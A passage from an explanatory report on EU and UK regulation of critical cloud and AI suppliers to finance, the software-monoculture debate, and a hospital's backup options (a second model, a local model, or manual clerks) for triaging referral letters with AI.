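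In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical suppliers. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and SAP, along with telephone companies and data-centre operators. One of the authorities examines how each supplier manages its risks, including those from subcontractors, and recommends improvements. If the supplier refuses, the authority can publish the refusal. As a last resort, financial firms may have to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order would send all of that supplier's customers to its rivals at about the same time, which could cause the kind of surge that makes outages spread, so regulators would presumably hesitate to use it against a large cloud company.

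In the UK, the Treasury chooses the suppliers, which the law calls critical third parties, and three regulators oversee them jointly. The first four, from 13 July 2026, were Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). The Treasury added five more on 17 November, including the payments company Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident (Bank of England, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties*, 2026). Regulators can also ask for a review from inside the company (Claims Journal, 2024).

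At the beginning of December 2026, neither list included a company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future, though he gave no date. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models as well as computing. But UK oversight covers only specific services that the financial system relies on, so the designation of Google Cloud doesn't mean regulators examine Google's Gemini models.

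In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee pressed for faster action and recommended designating the AI and cloud companies that finance depends on most. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said that specific AI firms might need to be designated later. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. But both regimes react to dependence after it has formed, since a supplier qualifies only once many firms would struggle without it.

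The rules for the financial firms themselves matter more for backups:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Optional, but firms must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives | Optional |
| Exit plan | Compulsory for services that support critical or important functions | Regulators expect one for important outsourced services |
| Testing | At least once a year for the systems behind those functions; firms must also test their exit plans | Firms must test whether they can keep important services within set limits on disruption |

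A bank with an excellent exit plan for moving to another supplier over nine months may still have no backup to use during a three-hour outage. The UK's limits on disruption come closer to requiring a backup, because a firm that can't restore a service in time has to change how it provides that service. It may buy from a second supplier, but it may instead simplify the service or train staff to do the work by hand.

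Neither regime covers our hospital. The hospital may benefit if a cloud company improves its service for every customer to satisfy the banks' regulators, but no financial regulator will check whether the hospital's clerks can still sort letters.

### The argument over software monoculture

Computer security specialists have long asked whether organisations should buy from several suppliers. In September 2003, Daniel Geer and six other specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They argued that when nearly all computers share the same flaws, one attack can spread to nearly all of them. They also said Microsoft tied its programs together so closely that customers found it hard to leave. One of their proposals was a rule that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in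 a government or a critical industry. Some of Microsoft's competitors belonged to the trade association that published the report.

Such a rule could slow the spread of a malicious program. Suppose that when every computer runs the same system, each infected computer passes the program to three others. The tenth round of spread then adds 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, infections. If only half the computers are vulnerable, each infected computer passes it to 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round adds about 58. The program still spreads, but defenders have much more time to stop it. It would die out only if the vulnerable share fell below a third.

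In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), Ken Birman and Fred Schneider argued that the right defence depends on what an attacker exploits. A monoculture is safer against the many attacks that exploit careless settings, because an organisation with a single system can learn to configure it well. Against attacks that exploit programming errors, software can automatically rearrange each copy of a program in memory, so that an attack written for one copy fails on the next. If an attacker has stolen a trusted employee's password, running several systems makes little difference. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture combined with this kind of automatic diversity is a sensible defence.

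Their argument about settings applies directly to AI, since a hospital with two models has two sets of access keys, instructions and logs to maintain. Their solution for programming errors transfers less well. Rearranging a program in memory doesn't change its answers, so a rearranged copy of a language model would misread the same letter as the original. The nearest equivalent is to give one model differently worded instructions, but Nogueira and colleagues' tests suggest this is a poor substitute for a second model.

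Geer and colleagues were also concerned with a whole population of computers, and a single buyer can have different interests. Suppose two models fail independently, each on 1% of days. A hospital that uses one model loses 400 letters on one day in a hundred. If it splits the letters equally between the two, it loses 200 on about two days in a hundred, so the average loss is the same. Splitting helps a single hospital only if the working model can take over the other's share. A region of twenty hospitals also benefits if half use each model, because when one model fails, ten hospitals keep working and can take some urgent patients from the rest.

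Adding a backup supplier makes an outage less likely but a leak of patients' letters more likely, because a breach at any one supplier can expose them. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a data breach in a year, sending letters to two raises the hospital's risk to about 2%. Every model also needs its own contract, tests after each update, and staff who understand how it behaves. In IBM's survey, 72% of executives said they would accept a 20% increase in cost for more flexibility in their choice of suppliers, though their answers don't commit them to paying it.

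Some companies do pay for redundancy. According to Wraight, Form3 runs its payment services on several clouds at once so that it doesn't have to start up an untested backup when one fails. That makes sense for a company whose whole business is moving payments without interruption, but it would be harder to justify for the hospital's referral letters.

### What the hospital could buy

Besides its main model, the hospital could realistically rent a model from another company, run a smaller downloaded model on its own computers, or keep a manual procedure with the form and trained clerks.

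| Problem | Second rented model | Smaller local model | Form and clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main supplier fails for three hours | Covered, unless both use the same cloud or the second is overloaded | Covered | Urgent letters covered; the rest wait |
| Main model is withdrawn for six weeks | Covered, unless the same law or decision affects both | Covered, probably with more mistakes | Covered for as long as the hospital can spare the clerks |
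| Main model misreads a kind of letter | Some errors caught, if it reads every letter | Some errors caught, with more false alarms | Errors caught if a rule names the case or a clerk reads the letter independently |
| The hospital's network or power fails | Not covered | Covered only with emergency power and a local copy of the letters | Covered if staff can print or collect the letters |
| Continuing work | Contract, access keys, tests after updates | Hardware, security updates, somebody who can repair it | Regular practice and measurement |

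The local model's lower accuracy matters much more in a long interruption. Suppose a tenth of the letters are urgent, and the rented models recognise 95% of these while the local model recognises 85%. During a three-hour outage, about 15 urgent letters arrive, and the local model would miss one or two more than a rented one. Over six weeks, 1,200 arrive, and it would miss 120 more. A hospital that relies on a local model for that long should add clerks, who could start with the letters that the form flags.

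The manual procedure should come first, because it is the only one of the three that can work without computers. It also makes the other two safer, since someone has to settle the letters on which two models disagree. If the hospital most fears a supplier's decision or a change in the law, a local model protects best. A second rented model is better for catching misread letters, provided the hospital has tested both models on the same letters and can afford to run both every day.

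If the hospital only wants cover for outages, it can rent the second model on standby. It would sign the contract and the data-protection agreement in advance, connect the model to the booking system, and send it only invented letters until it is needed. On ordinary days, only one company would then receive real patients' letters. A monthly test with a few dozen invented letters would show whether the access key still works and whether the booking system can still read the model's marks.
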